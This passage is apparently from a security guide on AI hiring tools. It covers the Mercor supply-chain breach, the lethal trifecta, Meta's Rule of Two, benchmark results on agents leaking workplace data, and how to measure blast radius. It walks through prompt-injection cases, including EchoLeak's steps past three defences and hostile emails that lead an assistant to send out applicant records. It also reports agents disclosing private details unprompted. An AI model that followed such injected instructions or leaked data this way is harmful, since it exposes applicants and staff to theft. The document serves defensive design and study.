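Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law, mostly to produce training data for AI companies, and uses AI to screen and interview them. The attack on Mercor started with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. According to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM that collected credentials from the systems that installed it. Someone found and removed the code within hours, but LiteLLM is typically downloaded millions of times a day, and Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" that the attack had reached.

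A poisoned library runs with the permissions of the program that includes it. LiteLLM needs keys for the AI services it connects to, but not keys to interview recordings or source code. If all those keys sit in the same environment, code hidden in the library can usually read them all. Mercor has not said which keys the attackers got or what those keys opened. There is a hint in its list of repairs, which includes regularly replacing all credentials for its cloud platforms, code storage and online services, and adopting stricter cloud policies.

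Public figures for the stolen data come mainly from Lapsus$, an extortion group that later listed Mercor on its leak site. SecurityWeek reported a claim of over 4 terabytes, including candidate profiles, video interviews, source code and passwords, while The Record reported "hundreds of gigabytes". Nolan described samples the group had published, which appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some real data, but they don't confirm the total.

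A breakdown of the claim circulated soon afterwards. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a plaintiffs' law firm, summarises a complaint that lists about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, or about 4.15 terabytes in total. The matching totals are not independent confirmation, because the complaint cites public reporting and SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks, traced a similar breakdown to the group's own claims.

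Mercor (2026) confirmed much less when it announced on 25 June that outside investigators, including Google's Mandiant, had finished their work. It said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that there was no evidence of fraud. It also said the attackers had not affected any employee data, but most of the experts are contractors, whom Mercor counts separately from employees. Mercor did not give the number of victims or mention the 4 terabytes.

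The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Nolan equates a terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video. At that rate, 3 terabytes would hold about 6,000 half-hour interviews, or 0.12% of Mercor's experts. The claimed 211 gigabytes of candidate records is harder to reconcile with a very limited subset, because it would allow about 42 kilobytes for each of five million people, more than enough for a résumé's text. But Mercor's wording covers only "sensitive" information and may leave out people who had only a name and an email address exposed.

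PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported at least seven class actions against Mercor by 23 April. Plaintiffs alleged that the breach had exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Some also objected to Mercor's ordinary practices, such as training AI models on recorded candidate interviews. Mercor strongly disputed the claims. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reported one complaint's estimate that the breach had affected more than 40,000 people in the United States. That is under 1% of Mercor's experts, but the estimate is an allegation, and Mercor has not published its own figure.

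Accounts of the commercial damage also conflict. Meta paused its work with Mercor in April and later ended it, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor said in a June statement that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. Both accounts can be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

Mercor's explanation of why its customers lost so little is the best evidence in this case for limiting access. Mercor said many of them work on their own platforms rather than Mercor's, so their information was not there to steal. Mercor could have applied the same idea internally by keeping the keys to interview recordings away from any system that ran LiteLLM. Short-lived credentials, covered in "Enforcing the limits outside the model", would have given the thieves less time to use the ones they stole.

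An employer that buys an AI hiring tool may not know that it contains LiteLLM, or any of the dozens of other libraries that could carry hostile code. The supplier radius therefore includes the vendor's own suppliers. Limiting the data the vendor held would have reduced the harm from the poisoned LiteLLM release, which a review of the vendor's contract would not have revealed.

### The FBI's jobs portal

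A more serious breach of a job application system may have followed in September 2026. ShinyHunters, another extortion group, claimed to have stolen 2 to 3 terabytes of data on nearly all FBI agents and on people who had applied for FBI jobs, according to CBS News' *Cybercriminal group claims it stole FBI personnel and applicant data*. The application portals went offline. Help Net Security's *FBI job portals remain offline after ShinyHunters claims breach via PeopleSoft zero-day* (2026) reports that the group also claimed to have reached systems that handle background checks, staff medical records and investigative information.

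The FBI has since confirmed part of this. SC Media's *FBI contractor removed after data breach due to unapplied security patch* reports that the bureau acknowledged a breach of a third-party platform that affected thousands of employees. A contractor had not installed a patch for PeopleSoft, Oracle's human resources software. The bureau did not confirm the group's full list of systems or give a number of applicants. Reuters matched the details of eight people in the leaked data to public sources, so some of the data appears authentic, but the matches are little evidence about the rest.

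ShinyHunters had used the same PeopleSoft flaw in May and June, mostly against universities. Some organisations blocked requests to the vulnerable address with a firewall rule but did not patch the software. Mandiant found that the group got past such rules by writing the address in a slightly different form. Filters for injected text fail in a similar way when an attacker rewords an instruction.

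Before the FBI's confirmation, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck argued in SC Media's *FBI probes ShinyHunters claims of massive agent data theft* that a recruiting portal should have permission to submit applicants' records but not to retrieve employees' data. This limit would not have fixed the unpatched software, and an intruder who controls the server behind the portal may be able to get around permissions set on that server. The limit works best when the portal runs on a separate system that can add records to the main database but cannot read them back. The example firm could apply the same limit to its careers page, which does not need to open the other 60,000 records to accept applications.

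## Why combining data in one context enlarges the damage

At McHire, a check on each request would have stopped one restaurant's account from reaching other restaurants' applicant data. A server can make that check because it handles each request for a record separately. Once a tool has put several people's records into a model's context window, there is no such check, and the model can use any of them in anything it writes next. Context aggregation means placing data from several people, sources or systems in one context window, or within reach of one session. It increases the data a successful attack can reach and also causes leaks without an attack.

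### Sources times channels

Ordinary software moves data along routes that a programmer chose. A program that copies a candidate's name onto a calendar invitation cannot add her salary expectations unless someone writes code to do so. A model has no such routes. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) makes much the same point as David C, that a model cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from. A sentence in one person's résumé can therefore influence an email to someone else, and an entry in a staff calendar can turn up in a candidate's summary.

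A tool with data from m sources in its context and k outbound channels has m × k possible flows. Suppose the example firm's summariser can read three sources (the applicant's own documents, job descriptions and other applicants' records) and has two channels (the shared ATS record and links inside a summary), giving six flows. The scheduler reads two sources, applicants' emails and staff calendars, and sends through two channels, email and invitations, giving four flows. If the firm replaces both tools with one assistant that holds both sets of permissions, the assistant has five sources and four channels, giving 20 flows. Ten of those flows did not exist before, although nobody has granted a new permission, and one of the ten runs from other applicants' records to outgoing email.

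In general, joining two tools adds m₁k₂ + m₂k₁ flows, because each tool's sources can now reach the other's channels. This count weights all flows equally, but some do more damage than others. A job description that leaks into an invitation does no harm, since the firm has already published it. The count is therefore more useful for identifying routes to check than for measuring damage.

### Batches of résumés

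The simplest kind of aggregation is a batch, where a summariser reads several résumés in one context. Suppose a share p of résumés carries instructions and each context holds n résumés. Any one applicant has n − 1 neighbours, and the chance that none of them carries an instruction is (1 − p)^(n−1). With N applicants in total, the expected number who share a context with somebody else's injected text is therefore:

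N(1 − (1 − p)^(n−1))

At the example firm, N is 3,000. The hireEZ matching data described in "Hidden text in résumés and how well it is caught" gives a p of 1.19% × 9.5%, or 0.113%. The rate across that whole study was lower, about 0.07%.

| Résumés in each context | Applicants beside injected text, p = 0.113% | Applicants beside injected text, p = 0.07% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | about 30 | about 19 |
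| 20 | about 64 | about 40 |
| 75 (a whole role) | about 241 | about 150 |

The number of injected résumés is the same in every row, about three at the higher rate. Only the number of other people who share a context with each one changes. If each context held a whole role, those three résumés would typically fall into three of the 40 roles, and each would share a context with 74 other people.

The formula assumes that injected résumés are spread independently across the batches. That is roughly true when job seekers each decide on their own to inject a résumé, but not when someone is trying to steal data. A thief who applies for all 40 roles under false names gets into every role-sized batch, alongside all 3,000 genuine applicants, whatever the value of p. In batches of ten, the same 40 applications would share batches with only 360 others.

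It also assumes that the model follows every instruction it reads. If it followed one in 50, the figure would fall from 241 applicants to about five. A leak also requires an outbound channel, because an instruction to reveal the other 74 applicants' details gains the attacker nothing if the output goes only to the recruiter's screen. Distorting a ranking doesn't require one, and the sentence of praise that Baxi and colleagues tested pushed other candidates down without any data leaving the system.

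The zero in the first row is correct only if the model cannot fetch more records while it works. A model with unrestricted use of a key to the whole ATS could fetch them.

### The lethal trifecta in a general assistant

An employer can also connect a general-purpose office assistant to its ATS, email and calendar. Willison warns about this kind of mixing. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination, in one system, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. Each capability is ordinary, and most useful assistants have at least two.

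| Connection | Private data | Text from strangers | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | 60,000 applicant records | Résumés, cover letters, form answers | The shared record; links inside summaries |
| Email | A recruiter's mailbox | Any incoming message | Outgoing email |
| Calendar | 1,500 staff calendars | Invitations from outside the firm | Invitations to outside guests |

Email alone completes the trifecta, as does a calendar that accepts and sends outside invitations. Splitting the assistant into three separate tools would therefore not make any of them safe, but it would limit the data exposed through each. An attacker whose message manipulated an email-only assistant could reach one mailbox, whereas the same message to the combined assistant could expose 60,000 records.

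The attack would look like routine work. Someone writes to a recruiter, perhaps about a vacancy, and includes instructions aimed at the assistant. When the recruiter later asks for a summary of her inbox, the assistant reads the message, looks up records it doesn't need for the summary, and sends them out in a reply or an invitation. Every step uses a permission that the firm granted, so it would pass the permission checks in the ATS and the mail server.

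Willison says that vendors have fixed almost all the reported cases in their own products, usually by closing the outbound path. That fix fails when a customer combines products, because no single vendor controls the whole set. The employer therefore has to check the combination. Willison blames the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for plugging tools into assistants, for encouraging such combinations. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that security teams verify on whose behalf an agent acts and keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

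Willison also dismisses filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. That standard is a little harsh for a firm whose main problem is applicants hiding white text in their résumés, but it is right for one facing a determined thief. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, reports a test in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences and kept adjusting their attacks until they got through. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the 12 were PromptGuard and DataSentinel, the detectors that did poorly on hidden résumé text. Adaptive attacks succeeded 80% of the time against DataSentinel, which fixed attacks had never beaten.

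### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of the trifecta in a workplace assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot works inside Outlook, Teams and other Office programs and can read whatever emails and files its user can read. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the account by its discoverers at the security company Aim Security:

1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains text aimed at Copilot.
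2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about internal matters. Copilot searches for relevant material and loads the attacker's email into its context alongside internal files.
3. Following the injected text, Copilot includes an image in its answer, and the image's web address contains sensitive details from the context.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the data inside it, to the attacker.

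Microsoft had defences at three of these points. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like a normal business request. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed one way of writing them. The program loaded images only from approved domains, so the researchers went through an approved Microsoft service.

Copilot could not send email, but the images in its answers were an outbound channel. An employer that considered only what the assistant could send might have missed it. The example firm's recruiters read AI-written summaries inside the ATS all day. If the ATS displays images or live links in those summaries, the summariser has an unintended outbound channel.

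The researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no use against customers. EchoLeak demonstrated that one outside email could get internal data out of a widely used product despite three defences, but it does not show how often criminals attempt this.

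The same analysis describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web to write reports. If a user had connected it to Gmail, a message with hidden instructions could make it collect data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. An employer relying on its own network logs could not tell afterwards whether any data had left. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no evidence of victims.

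Reddy and Gujral argue that keeping outside email and internal documents in separate contexts would have stopped EchoLeak. They also propose access control based on where data came from and stricter rules on which web addresses the program may load. All three measures would block a data flow outright instead of trying to detect an attack. They also suggest labelling outside text so that the model treats it as information, not instructions, but such labels gave limited protection in the tests that Zhang and colleagues cite. Separation also has a drawback for recruiting, because an assistant that ignores outside email cannot read applicants' replies, which are most of what a scheduler needs to see.

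### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

A session here ends when the agent restarts with a fresh context window. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent must not run on its own, and a person or another reliable check must approve its actions.

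What a hiring assistant can do depends on which property is removed or limited. Without [A], it could arrange debriefs among staff, using hiring stages and calendars, as long as it read nothing an applicant had written. In most systems this excludes even the name field, because the applicant typed it. Without [B], it could answer general questions from applicants using the published job advertisement. With [C] limited, it could read résumés and records and either draft messages for a recruiter to check and send, or write only to recipients the firm trusts.

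Recruiters would probably find the last version most useful. With 300 interviews a month, a coordinator would approve around 14 invitations each working day, which is manageable. Meta warns that users may confirm such requests blindly, and the coding-agent users approved 93% of prompts, which suggests that they will. An approval screen that shows the recipient, the full text and any links gives the coordinator some chance of noticing a problem.

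An agent's configuration may also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with web access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. An assistant set up this way could research typical salaries online and then compare them with the firm's past offers, but it could not email anyone the result.

Both rules have gaps when applied to hiring. The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison pointed out when he praised Meta's rule for also covering changes of state. But he objected to the "safe" label on the overlap of [A] and [C] in Meta's diagram, because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any system that matters, so an agent without it can only act somewhere harmless,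 such as a sealed test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reading is coherent, but it makes the rule very strict for a summariser. A tool that reads one résumé and writes one paragraph into that applicant's record has untrusted input, private data and the power to change a system that matters, so under this reading it needs a person's approval for every summary. The same tool with access to all 60,000 records gets the same count, although an attacker could take far more with it. Because the rule counts capabilities without measuring how much each one covers, an employer also needs a measure of blast radius.

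Dropping [C] does not stop an attacker from manipulating the answer either. Meta says its rule does not address misinformation in an agent's response, which it considers a lower-consequence outcome. In recruiting, this may be the most common harm. A recruiter who believes a manipulated summary may turn down a better candidate.

The two rules also do not limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. The attackers at Mercor did not need a model to follow instructions. Meta lists excessive privileges among the problems its rule does not solve and says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. Both rules are therefore best used as a quick test of a proposed combination of tools. Answering "yes" to all three questions is a good reason to stop and redesign, but a single "no" does not show that the access is narrow enough.

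### Leaks without an attacker

Aggregation also causes leaks when everyone involved is honest, because the model has to decide which information in its context belongs in a particular message. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well workplace agents make that decision. The name refers to contextual integrity, the theory that whether information is private depends on the setting, so a fact may be appropriate to share between two colleagues but not with a third.

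The researchers built 125 invented office tasks, such as sending a colleague feedback on recent work. Each task had a sender, a recipient and eight pieces of relevant material, four necessary for the message and four unsuitable for that recipient. The agent searched simulated email, chat, calendars and meeting notes for the material, then wrote the message. HR and recruiting records, including interview notes and offer letters, made up 15.6% of the unsuitable material. Another model judged which pieces the message included.

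The nine models tested disclosed between 6.1% and 26.7% of the unsuitable items, and between 15.8% and 50.9% of their messages contained at least one. DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least but also delivered the fewest necessary items, at 53%. GPT-5 delivered 93% and leaked something in 27.8% of its messages. People who checked a sample found that the judging model's errors were usually missed leaks, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

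GPT-5 leaked something in 16.7% of messages to outsiders, 36% of those to superiors and 41.7% of those between peers. In recruiting, a message to a candidate would be in the first group, and one from a recruiter to a hiring manager would usually be in one of the other two. If the rate for outsiders carried over, 50 of the example firm's 300 interview emails a month would include something unsuitable. The actual rate would almost certainly be lower, because Fu and colleagues put four tempting items into every task and most interview emails involve none.

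Fu and colleagues also varied how much material they gave GPT-5, from one item of each kind to twelve. With more material, it leaked a smaller share of the unsuitable items, but a larger share of its messages contained a leak and it delivered less of what the recipient needed. For an applicant whose interview notes have gone to the wrong person, the share of messages with a leak matters more. Longer documents made the agent more useful but also made it leak more, which is a concern for anyone planning to give it whole interview transcripts.

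The easy remedies did little. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones, possibly because the small ones overlooked the sensitive details. More reasoning helped GPT-5 only slightly. Telling it to withhold sensitive information cut leaky messages from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of necessary items it delivered fell from 93% to 81%. Leaks increased when users asked for thoroughness, and leaky messages nearly doubled when users listed the material to include. In the paper's example, however, the user explicitly tells the agent to mention an HR case, so some of that increase comes from the agent following instructions.

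These tasks were invented, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness over longer stretches of work. It gave agents 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new emails, calendar entries and notes arriving between tasks. Depending on the model, 68.1% to 89.5% of single steps were free of privacy failures, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences were.

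That drop may have occurred because the agents had six chances to slip, not because growing context made them less careful. If the steps were independent, six at 89.5% would give a clean sequence 51% of the time, and six at 68.1% would do so 10% of the time, which is close to what Staab and colleagues found. Either way, an assistant that handles a candidate from application to offer has many more chances to slip than one that handles a single email.

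In a pilot study with 39 sequences, Staab and colleagues asked an agent to schedule a termination meeting. The agent revealed to the employee both a covert investigation and the plan to revoke their credentials. The researchers classify this as an error of audience or channel, a category that includes putting private details in a calendar description that every guest can read. A scheduler could make the same kind of error by copying an interviewer's doubts about a candidate into the candidate's invitation. Of the 87 privacy failures in the pilot, 67 came in steps where the agent had completed the task correctly, so a recruiter who checks only whether the meeting was booked would miss most of them.

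### Memory and search across sessions

Some tools keep data after a session ends. An assistant may save notes about a role or a candidate, and many tools build a searchable index of past documents and load the closest matches to each question. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy research on agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) warn that what an agent stores in one session can surface in another, for a different user. A hiring manager who asks about salaries could receive something a recruiter told the assistant about a candidate's medical leave.

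When a tool retrieves from an index, the firm also loses control of the batch size. If a recruiter searches for people with warehouse experience and the tool loads the 20 closest passages, the context can contain data from up to 20 applicants. The formula above underestimates this risk because retrieval is not random. An attacker can fill a résumé with terms recruiters search for so that the tool loads it repeatedly. EchoLeak also depended on retrieval, because the attacker's email had to match the employee's question before Copilot would load it.

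Instructions in stored text can also take effect years later. If 0.07% of the example firm's 60,000 records contain instructions, its index holds about 40 such résumés, most of them from people it has already rejected. In 2027, a more capable assistant with access to an email account could read a résumé written in 2024 to fool a summariser.

Memory weakens the Rule of Two as well, because the rule counts properties within a session and treats a fresh context window as a clean start. On Monday, an assistant that cannot send anything might read a résumé containing injected text and save a note that repeats it. On Tuesday, a new session with email access loads the note. If the firm treats the assistant's notes as trusted, neither session has broken the rule. A sensible reading would treat a note as untrusted if any untrusted text went into it.

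One partial solution is to check permissions before retrieval. In *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026), ordinary code between the model and the documents passes on only what the person asking is already allowed to see, so the model cannot disclose the rest. This would keep the recruiter's confidential notes from the hiring manager, provided the firm had set the permissions correctly. It would do little for a recruiter who is allowed to open all 60,000 records, because her assistant could load any of them. Thornton and colleagues also assume that everyone acts in good faith, so their design does not address a hostile résumé that she is allowed to read.

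Lahjouji and Colaco compared the available controls and found that only information-flow control covers both leaks from combining sources and leaks across sessions. It labels each piece of data and tracks the label as the data moves. "Enforcing the limits outside the model" describes how it works. A firm without it can still set an expiry date on the assistant's notes and leave rejected applicants out of the index. At the example firm, leaving them out would remove up to 57,000 records from every search.

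## How to measure blast radius

Taking 57,000 old records out of an assistant's search index reduces what one session can load, but a thief with the assistant's key to the ATS could still open all 60,000. The session and the key therefore need separate blast-radius figures, and the vendor needs its own. An employer can work out all three from the tool's settings, a few questions to the vendor and perhaps a day of testing.

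### Listing what a tool can reach

The first step is to list the tool's actual permissions, which may go beyond what the vendor's product page suggests. An administrator can read the scopes in the settings of the ATS, the calendar and the mail server, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also counts delegated tokens and services that will act on the tool's behalf. For example, if the ATS automatically emails a rejection to anyone whose score falls below a cut-off, the summariser can trigger an email by writing a low score, even without any email permission.

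For each permission, the employer writes down:

- the records it opens, and the fields within each record;
- the objects it can change, and whether anyone can undo the change;
- the outbound channels it provides;
- the time the firm would need to notice misuse and revoke access.

Blast radius depends partly on which fields a tool can read. A summariser needs only the résumé, the form answers and the job description, but a key to the whole record also exposes phone numbers, salary expectations and interviewers' notes. Permission to calculate statistics also counts as read access, because totals and averages can reveal one person's data. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database assistant that gives the total tax paid in all regions, then the total for all regions except one. If the missing region has a single taxpayer, the difference is that person's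 tax. Similarly, an assistant that may report only average salary expectations would reveal an applicant's figure if someone asked for the average of all 75 applicants and then the average without that applicant.

Whether a change is reversible depends partly on how soon it must be undone. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that delegate work to each other, rates irreversibility against the recovery-time objective, which is how soon an organisation needs a system working again. If a tool deletes interview notes the evening before a debrief, a backup that takes three days to restore is too late. An administrator can correct a manipulated score in seconds if the ATS keeps earlier versions, but the firm can't easily take back a rejection it sent because of that score.

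Some records lead to further access. At McHire, each applicant's data included a token for logging in as that person, so the list should have included everything the token gave access to. The same applies to tools that read each other's output. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, counts the permissions of other agents that an agent can influence, for example by writing to a file that they read. At the example firm, the summariser writes to the shared record and the scheduler reads it, so an injected instruction that survives into a summary could reach email and 1,500 calendars. Parisel treats such a path as a reason to review the permissions, not as proof that anyone could exploit them.

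### Three figures for one summariser

Let C be the people whose data is in the context window, K the people whose records the key opens, and V the people whose data the vendor stores on its own systems. Counting each person once:

- session radius = the number of people in C, or in C and K together if the model can use the key;
- credential radius = the number of people in K;
- supplier radius = the number of people in V and in K for every key the vendor holds.

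The table applies the session and credential formulas to the example firm's summariser.

| Summariser's access | Session radius | Credential radius |
|---|---|---|
| Key to the whole ATS, which the model can use | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Key to the whole ATS; ordinary code gives the model 75 résumés | 75 | 60,000 |
| Key to the whole ATS; ordinary code gives the model one résumé | 1 | 60,000 |
| Key to one role, which the model can use | 75 | 75 |
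| Key to one role; ordinary code gives the model one résumé | 1 | 75 |
| Key to one résumé, which expires after the task | 1 | 1 |

Putting one résumé in each context protects the other applicants from a manipulated model and prevents the spread between neighbours calculated in "Why combining data in one context enlarges the damage". But the credential radius stays at 60,000, because a thief uses the key without going through the model. A vendor that answers a question about data access by describing its small context windows has addressed the manipulated model but not the stolen key.

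A small context doesn't limit the session's access either if the model can use the key to fetch more records. Wang and colleagues report that many database assistants connect through one shared account that can read far more than most users are allowed to. Because every query comes from that account, the database can't apply the limits of the person asking. In their example, a user asks for a guide to the database with sample rows from every tax table, and the assistant returns personal records that the user has no right to open. A recruiter with access to one role could get records of applicants for other roles in the same way, without any injected text.

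Limiting each key to one role helps only if the firm or vendor stores the keys separately. The example firm would need 40 keys, and a thief who found them all in one configuration file would have access to the records of 3,000 people.

The supplier radius depends on how long the vendor keeps data. Suppose each role stays open for two months, so the summariser handles about 18,000 applications a year. If the vendor keeps every résumé for a year, a break-in there could expose 18,000 people, even if each key opened a single résumé and expired within minutes. If the vendor also holds a key to the whole ATS, the figure rises to 60,000. If it supplies the scheduler as well, the break-in could also expose 1,500 calendars.

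The vendor's other customers make it a more attractive target without increasing the example firm's own loss. Together, 200 customers of the same size would have 12 million records. The other customers may also slow the response, because the vendor would have to replace hundreds of keys at once.

### Adding rate and time

The credential radius is what a thief could take with unlimited time. A simple illustrative model adds a limit on speed:

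loss ≤ min(R, r × t)

R is the number of records the key reaches, r is the number of records the ATS will release per hour, and t is the number of hours from the first misuse until the key stops working. If a key to the whole ATS keeps working for 24 hours after the first misuse, and the ATS releases 500 records an hour, the loss is at most 12,000 records, a fifth of the database. The 500 is an assumption that a firm should replace with its own system's limit.

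| Records the key reaches | Records an hour | Hours until the key stops working | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 500 | 24 | 12,000 |
| 60,000 | 500 | 63 (Friday 6 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m.) | 31,500 |
| 60,000 | 50 | 63 | 3,150 |
| 75 | 500 | 24 | 75 |

If roles stay open for two months, the summariser receives about 50 applications a day, so a limit of 50 records an hour would rarely delay it. That limit would cut the most records a thief could copy over a weekend by nine-tenths. If the key only opens one role's records, a lower limit or quicker detection helps little, because a thief could copy all 75 records in nine minutes at 500 an hour. Monitoring is therefore most valuable for tools whose access the firm cannot narrow.

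The model has important gaps. A thief will probably start with the most useful records, and 3,150 is enough to cover every current applicant. A patient thief might take only 20 records an hour to avoid attention, which adds up to 43,200 over 90 days. A limit on requests is much weaker than a limit on records if one request can return 100 applicants.

The hours of exposure also run until someone revokes the key, even if someone fixes the flaw first. Removing the hostile code from LiteLLM, for example, did not revoke the credentials it had already collected.

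A firm can measure t with a drill. A colleague starts using a copy of the key on a Friday evening without warning the recruiting team, and an observer records when somebody notices and when the requests begin to fail. If nobody notices, the firm has no basis for a figure below R.

### Testing with dummy records

A tool's settings show what it should be able to reach, but its actual reach may be smaller or larger. *AgentXploit* (2026), a paper on finding attacks against AI agents, searches an agent's code and configuration for possible attack paths, but notes that this does not establish that the paths work. Underestimating a tool's reach is more dangerous than overestimating it. At McHire, a review of an ordinary restaurant account's permissions could easily have missed that the account could open the records of applicants to other restaurants.

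An employer can test a tool's reach with dummy applicants, invented people whose records contain a distinctive marker in every field. For the example firm's summariser, the test could run as follows:

1. Create one dummy in the role that the summariser is working on, one in another open role, one among past applicants and one in a confidential search that only a few recruiters can see.
2. Request all four records directly with the key, without using the model. The records and fields that come back give the tested credential reach.
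3. Run the summariser normally, then ask it to fetch the other three dummies. Search its output and the ATS log for the markers to find the tested session reach.
4. Use the key to change a dummy's score and delete a note, then time how long it takes to restore them.
5. Place an image or link to a web address that the firm controls in a dummy's summary, and check whether opening the record sends a request there.

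The dummy record in the summariser's own role is a control. If the tool can't read that record, its failure to read the others isn't evidence that its access is limited. Wang and colleagues found this problem with DataInterpreter, an open-source data assistant that looked resistant to attack largely because it often failed to connect to the database. When it did connect, attacks reached further than on any other system they examined.

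A tool that fails to reach a record in a test may still be able to reach it. For instance, the model may refuse one request and accept the same request in different words. If the tool reaches more data in testing than its settings suggest, the firm should use the larger figure. If it reaches less, the firm should keep the figure from the settings until someone finds the control that blocked the request and confirms that it is ordinary code, such as a permission check in the ATS.

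Dummies can also help the firm detect a theft sooner if it leaves them in place. Suppose it spreads 60 of them among its 60,000 records and sets an alarm for any request that opens one outside the tool's current task. A thief who copies k records at random will miss them all with a probability of about (1 − k/60,000)^60. The chance of an alarm is 63% after 1,000 records and 95% after 3,000, which takes six hours at 500 records an hour. Thieves may not choose at random, so some dummies should look like recent applicants. The firm should also keep its list of dummies outside the ATS, where the stolen key can't open it.

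### Published measures

Researchers have proposed several ways to score blast radius, which measure quite different things. Wang and colleagues use a five-level scale for attacks that make a data assistant do something unauthorised. The table shows the scale and the results for DataInterpreter and DB-GPT, another open-source system, across 150 attempts on each.

| Level | How far the unauthorised effect spreads | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT |
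|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| 1 | One response | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| 2 | Later turns in the same session | 8.0% | 18.7% |
| 3 | The container or sandbox that the agent runs in | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| 4 | The host computer, the network or files outside the agent's workspace | 9.3% | 0.0% |

DB-GPT runs its code in Docker, which isolates a program from the host computer. Attacks on it succeeded more often than attacks on DataInterpreter, but none escaped the container. Between 2% and 5% of attempts reached the host in each of the other two open-source systems, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA. The researchers assigned the levels from records of what each system did, so the levels reflect how far attacks reached in testing.

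The study also covered two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent, but their internal activity was not visible, so only success rates are available. The published rates work out to one successful hijack in 150 attempts on Databricks and 18 in 125 on BigQuery. Both services were much easier to mislead than to hijack. When attackers planted a false rule or a forged policy document among the evidence, 80% to 88% of attempts produced the wrong answer they wanted. The blast-radius scale leaves out these attacks, which would include one that inflated a résumé score.

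The scale is useful for judging a vendor's sandbox, but it doesn't measure how many people are affected. An assistant that listed all 60,000 applicants in one answer to someone entitled to see only one would apparently score level 1 if the effect ended there, while an assistant that wrote a harmless file outside its workspace would score level 4.

Parisel's measure concerns combinations of permissions. He represents an organisation as a tree, with the whole enterprise at the top, divisions and departments below it, and individual resources at the ends. The distance between two permissions is:

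d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of the lowest point in the tree that contains both resources, counting the top as 0. F is a sensitivity multiplier from 1 to 2, set by the more sensitive resource. Each extra level of depth divides the distance by four, so permissions in the same department score much lower than permissions from opposite ends of the firm.

Suppose the example firm's tree has recruiting and office services at depth 1, the ATS under recruiting at depth 2, and individual roles at depth 3. Two roles share the ATS, so D = 2. The ATS and the staff calendars share only the firm itself, so D = 0. With F = 1.35, Parisel's value for authority to approve access to confidential data, the distances are:

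- two roles in the ATS: 1.35 × 2^−5 = 0.042;
- the ATS and staff calendars: 1.35 × 2^−1 = 0.675.

For a tool that opens confidential data itself, F appears to be 1.75, which gives 0.055 and 0.875. The second distance is 16 times the first in both cases. In his example, Parisel caps any one agent at 0.5, which would flag a tool that could reach both the ATS and the calendars, so the measure is a reasonable screen for a general assistant that connects everything.

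Parisel's distance measure is a poor guide to how many people a breach would affect. It judges an agent by the greatest distance between any two of its permissions, so a key to two roles with 150 applicants scores the same as a key to every role in the ATS. Parisel also acknowledges that reading and deleting the same record are at distance zero, and that the model leaves out time and delays in revoking access. The result also depends on how someone draws the tree. If the firm placed the calendars and the ATS under one "people systems" branch, D would rise to 1 and the distance would fall from 0.675 to 0.169, although the tool could reach the same data.

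*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, rates a permission on three dimensions: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to reverse, and how widely its effects could spread, which it calls impact scope. Impact scope is low for an action confined to one user's session and high for one that affects a system shared by many customers. The overall risk is the highest of the three ratings.

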